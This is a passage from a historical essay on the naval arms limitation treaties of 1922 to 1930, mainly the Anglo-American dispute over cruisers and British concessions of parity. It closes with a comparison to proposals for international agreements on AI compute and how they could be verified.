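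The Pacific clause suited Britain. The restricted area for British islands began at 110 degrees east, which included Hong Kong but not Singapore, about six degrees further west. Australia, New Zealand and the islands off the Canadian coast were also exempt.

Merchant ships were another British advantage. The treaty banned fitting them out as warships in peacetime, except that owners could stiffen the decks to take guns of up to 6 inches. Britain could still convert its much larger merchant fleet once a war began.

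### Why a trading empire cared about cruisers

Equal numbers could satisfy two countries comparing battleships. Hall explains that a battle fleet only had to be strong enough to deter the enemy's, and two fleets of the same size could deter each other. Defending trade was different because a navy needed many ships to hunt down one raider. In 1914 and 1915 a few German cruisers did so much damage in the Indian and Pacific Oceans that Britain sent old battleships to help search for them.

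The number of cruisers a country needed depended on the length of its trade routes, the amount of shipping on them, whether the ships sailed in convoy, and how many bases it had. Planners between the wars turned these factors into elaborate formulas, but Hall thinks the question of how many were needed had no definite answer. Still, the British argued, with reason, that an enemy with fewer cruisers than they had could cut off much of Britain's food.

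British officers therefore called their need for cruisers "absolute", meaning that it did not depend on how many other countries had. The Americans had good reason to dislike this doctrine, because a cruiser that could protect British merchant ships could also stop American ones, as British warships had done from 1914 to 1917. If the United States had to accept whatever requirement Britain set for itself, Britain would remain superior in the type of ship best suited to a blockade.

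Hall also doubts that cruisers were the right answer to the danger the Admiralty described. Submarines had caused the food crisis of 1917, and the navy had fought them mainly with destroyers and depth charges. His criticism is sound about submarines, but surface raiders had also been a real danger in 1914 and 1915.

France added a legal objection to extending the Washington ratios when it ratified the treaty in August 1923. It declared that the ratios did not measure each country's maritime interests and could not apply to other types of ship. Britain held much the same view of its cruisers but was slower to openly tell the Americans.

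### The cruiser race after Washington

Most cruisers in service at the end of the war displaced between 3,000 and 5,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. The treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and designers soon treated these limits as targets. No major navy wanted to be without the larger type, because its smaller cruisers might have to fight one.

Britain led the way. Between 1922 and 1927 it laid down thirteen cruisers of 10,000 tons and one of 8,300, all designed for 8-inch guns. Hall gives these totals for 1926:

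| | Cruisers built and building | Total tonnage | 10,000-ton cruisers under construction | Further 10,000-ton cruisers authorised or projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 63 | 380,670 | 11 | 2 |
| United States | 40 | 334,560 | 2 | 6 |
| Japan | 43 | 289,701 | 6 | 4 |

Britain had 63 cruisers to the United States' 40, but its lead in useful cruisers was considerably greater. The United States had built no cruisers during the war, and its only modern ones in service were ten ships finished between 1923 and 1925, so most of the others must have been old.

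Congress noticed the gap. To save money, President Calvin Coolidge left the last three of eight authorised cruisers out of his budget for 1927, but Congress put them back. In February 1927 supporters of a larger navy tried to authorise ten more. That month Coolidge invited the other four Washington powers to a conference at Geneva on the ships the treaty had left out. Britain and Japan accepted, but France and Italy declined.

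### Geneva, 1927

Diplomats had not seriously prepared for the conference, which opened on 20 June, and the British and American navies had misread each other. The Americans believed that Britain had already accepted equality in smaller warships. At Washington Balfour had agreed to a figure of 450,000 tons for these ships, but he meant only those that sailed with the battle fleet, not the cruisers that patrolled trade routes.

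Rear-Admiral Hilary Jones, who later became the chief American naval delegate, had also visited London in 1926. He reported that Beatty "unequivocally agreed" to apply the Washington ratios to every class of warship, except that Britain would not want Japan to have as much as 60 per cent of its cruiser strength. If Jones understood him correctly, Beatty soon changed his mind.

The Admiralty had worked out its own needs in April. It wanted 25 cruisers with the battle fleet, five for every three battleships, and 45 more to protect trade. About 12 of the 45 would be refitting or refuelling at any time, leaving one cruiser for roughly every 2,500 miles of Britain's 80,000 miles of trade routes.

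The Admiralty then applied its method to the other two navies, using the distance and tonnage of each country's shipping at sea on 1 April 1926. It calculated that the United States needed 47 cruisers and Japan 21, compared with Britain's 70. The formula gave Britain the same proportion of fleet cruisers as the Americans but twice as many for trade.

The two sides counted in different units because the Americans wanted to limit tonnage and the British wanted to secure a certain number of ships.

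| Date in 1927 | Source of the proposal | Terms for cruisers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June | United States | 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for Britain and the United States |
| 5 July | Hilary Jones | No more than 400,000 tons each; the United States free to build 25 ships of 10,000 tons |
| 6 July | Britain | 70 cruisers for Britain |
| Late July | Britain | About 426,000 tons for Britain, within a limit of 590,000 for cruisers, destroyers and submarines together |

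They could not agree because Britain could have 70 ships within the American total only if both navies built few large ones. The highest American figure of 20 June would have allowed an average of under 4,300 tons across 70 ships. Under Jones's larger offer of 400,000 tons, matching his 25 large cruisers would have left Britain 150,000 tons for the other 45 ships, or about 3,300 tons each.

The British therefore proposed to limit the number of 10,000-ton cruisers and to keep the rest below 6,000 tons, with 6-inch guns. This would have been cheaper for everyone, but it suited Britain especially well. The United States had few overseas bases and so wanted long-range ships. A general move to 6-inch guns would also have made armed merchant ships more dangerous to cruisers, and Britain had more merchant ships to arm. Hugh Gibson, who led the American delegation, refused to accept guns smaller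 than 8 inches for new cruisers.

The British case was also weak because Britain's last proposal would have enlarged its cruiser fleet at a conference called to limit navies. In 1926 that fleet came to 380,670 tons, including ships under construction. Frank Kellogg, the American Secretary of State, told the British ambassador that accepting such figures would make the American government a "laughing stock". But Kellogg had not known that Jones was claiming 25 large cruisers when American plans provided for only 18, and Gibson later denied that the delegation had made the claim.

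In mid-July the British and Japanese delegates found a compromise that would give Britain and the United States 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers each, plus another 25 per cent in over-age ships. William Bridgeman, now First Lord of the Admiralty, supported it, but Beatty did not. On 19 July he told a Cabinet committee that the tonnage for small cruisers and destroyers was too low and that the Admiralty would not accept American equality in every class.

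The Cabinet recalled its delegates and then issued a statement that Hall finds close to duplicity. On 29 June ministers had said they did not question the American claim to parity. They now accepted that the two navies might be equal for a time but denied that equality was "an immutable principle". When the delegates returned to Geneva, the Americans replied that they would never limit one type of cruiser and leave the other free.

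Allen Dulles, the American legal adviser, suggested a compromise that would let a country that felt threatened by another's building reconvene the conference and, if that failed, leave the agreement at a year's notice. Lord Cecil, who had negotiated the naval truce of 1919 and was now Bridgeman's fellow delegate, wanted to accept a version that covered new 8-inch cruisers. He threatened to resign, ministers on Churchill's side responded with threats of their own, and the Cabinet rejected the proposal on 3 August. The conference broke up the next day, and Cecil resigned.

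Hall blames the failure at Geneva on the admirals' control of the negotiations and the lack of preparation. Carlyon Bellairs, a former naval officer who had criticised the Washington terms, told MPs that the admirals had begun to "fire broadsides at each other". Better diplomacy would certainly have helped, but the failure was not simply a misunderstanding, because Beatty and the Cabinet majority had understood the compromise and rejected it. Britain had conceded equality in battleships in 1922 partly because it expected to keep its lead in cruisers, and at Geneva the Americans asked for equality in cruisers too.

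### London, 1930

A different British government conceded three years later. Ramsay MacDonald, the Labour Prime Minister, and President Herbert Hoover both wanted an agreement and settled much of the dispute in 1929, before the admirals met again. Michael Hall (1990), in *Anglo-American Relations and Naval Policy, 1919-1930*, attributes the result to a "new realism" on both sides.

MacDonald cut the British requirement from 70 cruisers to 50. The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 allowed Britain 339,000 tons of cruisers and the United States 323,500. The Americans could have eighteen cruisers with 8-inch guns and Britain fifteen, but in return Britain could have more of the smaller type. Each country could have 150,000 tons of destroyers and 52,700 tons of submarines.

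Cruiser equality was adjusted so that Britain had 5 per cent more total tonnage than the United States but fewer of the most powerful ships. Britain had abandoned its doctrine of absolute need, accepting a total far below what it had asked for at Geneva and even below the tonnage it had built or begun by 1926.

Japan did better than it had in battleships, obtaining about 70 per cent of American strength in cruisers and destroyers combined, and equality in submarines. France and Italy stayed outside these limits, so Britain had to rely on an "escalator clause" that let it exceed its allowance if another country's building threatened it. According to Hall, Britain never used the clause against them, for fear of upsetting the agreement with America and Japan.

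The London treaty also changed the timetable for battleships. Its first article (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) committed the powers to start no replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, which extended the building holiday. Britain agreed to give up five of its older ships, the United States three and Japan one. That left the fleets at 15, 15 and 9 ships, the numbers the Washington schedule had set for 1936.

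The two navies therefore reached equality in numbers early, but not the exact equality due in 1942. The new ships needed for it were still unbuilt when Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving the Washington treaty, which expired two years later.

The fleets that Britain and the United States actually had also did not match the limits. For the first four years after the London treaty, both kept their cruisers, destroyers and submarines well below the permitted totals, partly to save money and partly because they expected another conference to lower the limits. The United States had a right to equality, but its navy built up to its allowance only under President Franklin Roosevelt, once Congress paid for the ships.

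### Did Britain lose its supremacy?

Historians disagree about what happened to Britain's actual sea power. Hall argues that the treaties let Britain "gracefully cede naval supremacy" to the United States while calling it parity. John Ferris distinguishes the symbol of sea power from its substance and holds that Britain remained the strongest sea power throughout the 1920s.

Hall measures each navy against the work it had to do. Britain kept ships in the West Indies, the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean, the Persian Gulf and the South Pacific, and it had to consider a possible threat from every other major navy. The United States faced no serious rival in its own hemisphere and had one large commitment outside it, in the Far East. It could also move its fleet between the Atlantic and the Pacific through the Panama Canal. Britain could never bring all its ships together, so an equal fleet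 left it weaker than the United States.

Ferris measures what each country could do at sea during the 1920s, and the figures support him. Britain had more capital ships, many more modern cruisers, and a network of bases that the Americans could not match. Gamble, who studies the Washington decision, also concludes that Britain "salvaged superiority in cruisers".

Hall's own evidence supports Ferris on this point. He describes the American fleet of smaller warships as small and unbalanced, and notes that during the London treaty Japan had more cruisers than the United States. A navy in that condition had not yet taken over British supremacy, although the United States had acquired the right to do so and the industry to use that right.

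For the 1930s Hall has the better case. Britain had accepted a lower limit on cruisers, and the shortage of orders had damaged its armament firms, as Beatty had predicted. By then Vickers-Armstrong was the only large supplier of heavy guns and armour. But the treaties were not the main cause of the shift in power, and Hall does not claim that they were. In 1913 Britain already made only a quarter as much steel as the United States. He thinks that unrestricted building would have ended in American superiority anyway and cost Britain much more.

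The comparison with the United States can also obscure Britain's more dangerous weakness, which was that it might have to fight Japan while another navy threatened it in Europe. War with America was unlikely. Hall describes Britain's aim as a modified two-power standard, meaning a fleet equal to the combined fleets of Japan and the strongest other European naval power. Hankey had suggested much the same standard in 1919.

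The Washington limits allowed Britain slightly more tonnage than Japan and France combined. Britain's final allowance was 525,000 tons, against 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 for France, a total of 490,000. The margin of 35,000 tons, or one battleship, would disappear if Italy, which had the same allowance as France, joined the other side, or if a few British ships were in dock. Hall writes that by the time Britain finished the Singapore base in 1937, conditions in Europe were already too dangerous for it to send the fleet to Singapore.

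## What the case shows about leaders who concede parity

Britain had faced a growing rival fleet before without offering it equality. In 1909, after reports that Germany was speeding up its shipbuilding, the government put eight capital ships into a single year's programme, and it kept a clear lead until the war. Lack of money, a common explanation for the later change, does not fully account for it, because the United States was a very different rival from Germany. According to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on the hobbyist site Naval Gazing, Britain would traditionally have outbuilt America and Japan as it had Germany, but the war had left it "nearly bankrupt". That description is too strong, since the government was planning a budget surplus.

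### Germany and America as naval rivals

The manufacturing shares below come from *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) by the British historian Paul Kennedy. The distances are the ones Asquith used in 1909.

| | Germany before 1914 | United States, 1919–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from Britain | 300 to 400 miles | 3,000 miles |
| Share of world manufacturing in 1913 (Britain 13.6%) | 14.8% | 32.0% |
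| Army | Among the strongest in Europe | Small in peacetime |
| Main demand in naval talks | British neutrality in a European war | An equal battle fleet |
| Attitude to a halt in building | Refused one in 1912 and 1913 | Proposed one in 1921 |

Distance mattered so much because of the German army. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who built the German fleet, wrote in 1897 that the fleet should be at its strongest between Heligoland, an island off the German coast, and the Thames. If Britain had lost control of those waters, Germany could have cut off Britain's food or landed troops that the small British army might not have stopped. A larger British fleet prevented both. Extra battleships added much less to Britain's safety against America, since they could protect trade but not hold the Canadian border.

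Relative industrial strength alone does not explain why Britain competed with Germany but conceded parity to the United States. By 1913 Germany had slightly passed Britain in manufacturing and made more than twice as much steel. Britain still won the naval race, largely because Germany also had to pay for an army to face France and Russia, and the German government put large new sums into that army in 1912 and 1913. The United States had no such neighbours, so it could put far more of its industry into ships if Congress agreed. Austen Chamberlain concluded that the Americans, "with their superior resources, would outstrip us in the race" (quoted in Maurer and Maurer, 2023, *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*).

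Britain and Germany also wanted different things. In February 1912 Lord Haldane, then the war minister, went to Berlin to discuss slowing the race. The Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany went to war, but ministers refused a promise that could have left France to fight alone. The next month Churchill publicly offered a pause. If Germany dropped the three ships it planned for 1913, Britain would drop five. Kaiser Wilhelm II replied that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. Churchill repeated the offer in 1913, and it failed again.

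In 1921 the United States itself proposed a much longer halt, and Britain had to give up less to accept it. Britain had to replace its alliance with Japan, but Japan joined the new treaty, and no friendly country lost British protection against an immediate threat. British ministers also thought war with America very unlikely, whereas before 1914 they had planned for war with Germany as a real possibility.

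Friendship with Britain was not enough to secure parity, however. Japan had been Britain's ally for almost twenty years and was even further away than America, yet Britain insisted on five capital ships to Japan's three. Australia and New Zealand feared Japan, and British possessions in Asia lay within its reach. Unlike the United States, Japan also lacked the industry to outbuild Britain. Admiral Kato said of a race with the United States that "we are simply not up to it".

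### What theories of power transition predict

Many writers would have expected more trouble when America caught up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that analysts since the Greek historian Thucydides have treated uneven growth between states as a cause of war. The American political scientist A. F. K. Organski gave the idea its modern form in *World Politics* (1958). He argued that the danger comes when states are equally strong, whereas older theories held that equal strength keeps the peace because neither side can be sure of winning. A rising state that dislikes the existing international order has to put up with it while weak, but may fight to change the rules once it is about as strong as the leader.

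Other writers think the leader is more likely to start the war. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argued that a declining power may attack while it still has a chance of winning. Britain had no such chance against the United States by 1919, as Hankey had told Lloyd George, so a preventive war would have made no sense even to a hostile government.

Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) examined sixteen cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war, and the rise of the United States past Britain was among the four that did not. The proportion is hard to interpret because it depends on Allison's choice of cases, but it has helped make Britain and America the standard example of a rising power overtaking a ruling one without war.

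Organski hardly saw the case as an exception. He thought the United States had grown rich in the order Britain had built, was broadly satisfied with it, and so had no reason to fight. But satisfaction is hard to judge without hindsight. Americans in 1919 had serious complaints about the British blockade and the Japanese alliance, and their naval officers talked of a possible war over trade. If "satisfied" only means that the two countries did not fight, the theory explains nothing. The theory works better if "satisfied" means that Britain could meet the main American demands without endangering itself. That was true of battleships in 1921, but it had not been true of Germany's earlier demand for British neutrality.

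In *The Rise and Fall of British Naval Mastery* (1976), Kennedy argued that British sea power had grown out of economic strength and declined with it. Gamble contrasts this with Mahan, who regarded command of the sea as a source of wealth because it let a country profit from trade and deny that profit to its enemies. If Mahan was right, Britain gave up an asset that helped to pay for itself, whereas on Kennedy's view a bigger fleet would have weakened the economy it depended on.

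Kennedy also treats parity as part of a longer retreat. In 1896 Britain had agreed, under American pressure, to arbitration over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, and in 1901 it let the United States build and control a canal across Central America on its own. These concessions let Britain concentrate on dangers nearer home. Because of them, the two countries had already settled the territorial disputes they might have fought over by 1921.

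Kori Schake puts more weight on how the two countries saw each other. *Safe Passage* (2017) follows them through nine periods of tension, from the Monroe Doctrine in 1823 to the Second World War. She argues that Britain became more democratic while the United States, through its conquest of the West, became more imperial. Each came to see the other as similar to itself and unlike other countries, which made American growth easier for Britain to accept.

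Kennedy's account fits the decision of 1919–22 better, because neither kinship nor a sense of likeness can explain why British policy changed so quickly. Schake's argument is more useful for the background, since it helps explain why so few people in Britain saw an equal American fleet as a reason to prepare for war, although the British had seen a smaller German fleet that way.

### How far one case can go

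Britain and America were unlikely to fight, so their peaceful agreement is weak evidence of what would happen if a leader conceded equality to a hostile country. Britain's rival in 1921 was rich, distant, friendly and willing to stop building warships, and the case does not show which of these conditions were necessary to avoid war. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*, attributes the agreement to a "confluence of factors".

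Comparing the United States with Germany helps only a little, because the two rivals differed in almost every respect. Japan is a more useful comparison for judging the importance of industrial strength, but it is only one more case. It seems safer to treat the treaty as evidence about how two countries can avoid an expensive naval race than as evidence that conceding parity keeps the peace.

### What made this bargain workable

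An agreement was easier to reach because it concerned battleships, which Robert Farley describes in 19FortyFive's *Asia's Arms Race* as "easy to define and hard to hide". The three largest navies kept only fifty capital ships between them, so the negotiators could list every one by name. Each new ship took years to build in a large open shipyard. The treaty only required each country to tell the others when it laid down a replacement ship, how large the ship would be and when it was finished, and it provided for no inspectors.

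Governments could check much of this for themselves. *ONI and the Washington Naval Conference of 1921-1922*, by the American naval officer Mark Munson, describes how US naval intelligence collected information for the American negotiators.

A ship's size was easier to conceal than its existence, as Chatfield had warned before the conference. Farley notes that Japan built ships slightly larger than the treaty allowed. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Japan built the giant *Yamato*-class battleships so secretly after the treaty's limits expired that British and American intelligence did not know how powerful the ships' guns and armour were. The *Yamato* class shows how much a government could hide about a battleship. Small breaches mattered less in the 1920s because a few thousand extra tons could not overturn a lead of several ships.

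The political mood in the rival country mattered as much as the weapon. Maurer and Maurer emphasise that voters, newspapers or politicians were pressing for savings in all three capitals. In Washington the pressure came from Congress, which would have had to pay for the American ships. This made Hughes's offer believable, since a government that could barely get money for its fleet had good reason to trade it away.

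But Britain also had to believe that the United States would build the ships if talks failed. A month before the conference, Harding told a friendly journalist off the record that if the other powers refused, "then the United States is going to go to it". Maurer and Maurer think a British or Japanese refusal would have let him push a naval programme through Congress. That is uncertain, given how unpopular the existing programme had become, but Chamberlain and Kato both took American strength seriously. If Congress had been eager for ships, it would probably have kept them, and if it had already cancelled them, Britain would have had no American cuts to bargain for.

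Britain and America could also accept equality with each other more easily because Japan, the third naval power, remained weaker than both. The National Interest argues that the American promise not to fortify Guam and the Philippines gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific, and that Hughes agreed because he did not expect Congress to fund bases there in peacetime.

This proved to be the weakest part of the settlement because it depended on Japan accepting permanent inferiority. By the mid-1930s, Japan's navy was demanding the equality that Britain had given America. Britain and the United States refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out of a new naval conference in London on 15 January 1936, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Japan's leaders had come to think that America's industrial strength mattered little if its politicians would not use it.

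### What Britain could choose

Britain could not control its distance from the United States, American steel output or the mood of Congress. It also could not choose when the United States would bargain, as Lloyd George had found in Paris in 1919.

Britain did have some choice over how to respond. Its ministers let the Americans know early that they would accept equality, and they avoided ordering ships that might have revived congressional support for a big navy. When they finally approved four, these were few enough to suspend without much loss. Above all, they accepted Hughes's offer while most of the American ships were still unfinished, since a few years later they might have had to ask for equality with a navy that was already stronger than their own.

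Ministers also chose what to concede. They gave up their lead in battleships and agreed to replace the Japanese alliance, but kept their freedom to build cruisers, which the Americans later contested. This improved Britain's terms with the United States, which did not want to dominate it, but would not have been enough with a rival that did.

Maurer and Maurer draw a different lesson for the present. They think the treaty succeeded because other countries feared American power, so the United States should strengthen its forces before it seeks a nuclear agreement with Russia and China. They also doubt that China would agree to limits before it has caught up, since it has no free press or elected legislature to demand savings. The history of 1921 supports their doubt about China. Their argument for strengthening American forces first is less straightforward, because the United States was then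 the challenger at sea, and its shipbuilding led Britain, the leading naval power, to negotiate. That precedent is not an obvious guide for a country that is already ahead.

### Comparisons with artificial intelligence

A few writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) mention the Washington treaty, mostly for its technical terms or as a warning. They do not use Britain's decision as a model for rivals sharing a lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to restrict AI development, notes only that the naval powers listed by name the ships they would scrap.

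*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks at how countries might end an agreement capping the computing power used to train AI systems. Finke finds the naval treaty relevant because it put numerical limits on ships that nobody had yet built. Citing the treaty's "relative success", Finke would allow no early withdrawal if no country outside the agreement could catch up. The naval treaty bound all five powers until the end of 1936, but Japan left at the first opportunity. If an outsider could catch up, Finke suggests four months' notice instead of the treaty's two years, because the fastest builders have finished a leading data centre in about four months.

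*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, uses the treaty to argue against any binding agreement on AI. It claims that Japan's departure left the other powers with navies designed around limits Japan no longer observed. Japan gained a head start, but it gave two years' notice, and the treaty then ended for everyone. The United States later ordered a fleet far beyond what Japan could match. Because Japan announced its departure, the treaty is a poor example of secret cheating, the article's main worry about AI.

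The article is more convincing on measurement, where it finds that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". Rendall and colleagues likewise write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Computing power is the usual substitute, but Finke points out that capping it would not stop progress, because developers could still improve their data and methods.

Checking such a cap would also require far more access than counting battleships did. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, a version of the same draft treaty, would require countries to report even training runs one-hundredth the size of the largest permitted ones, hand over the code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the risk that monitoring open enough to prove one side is complying may also show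 the other side where it is vulnerable.
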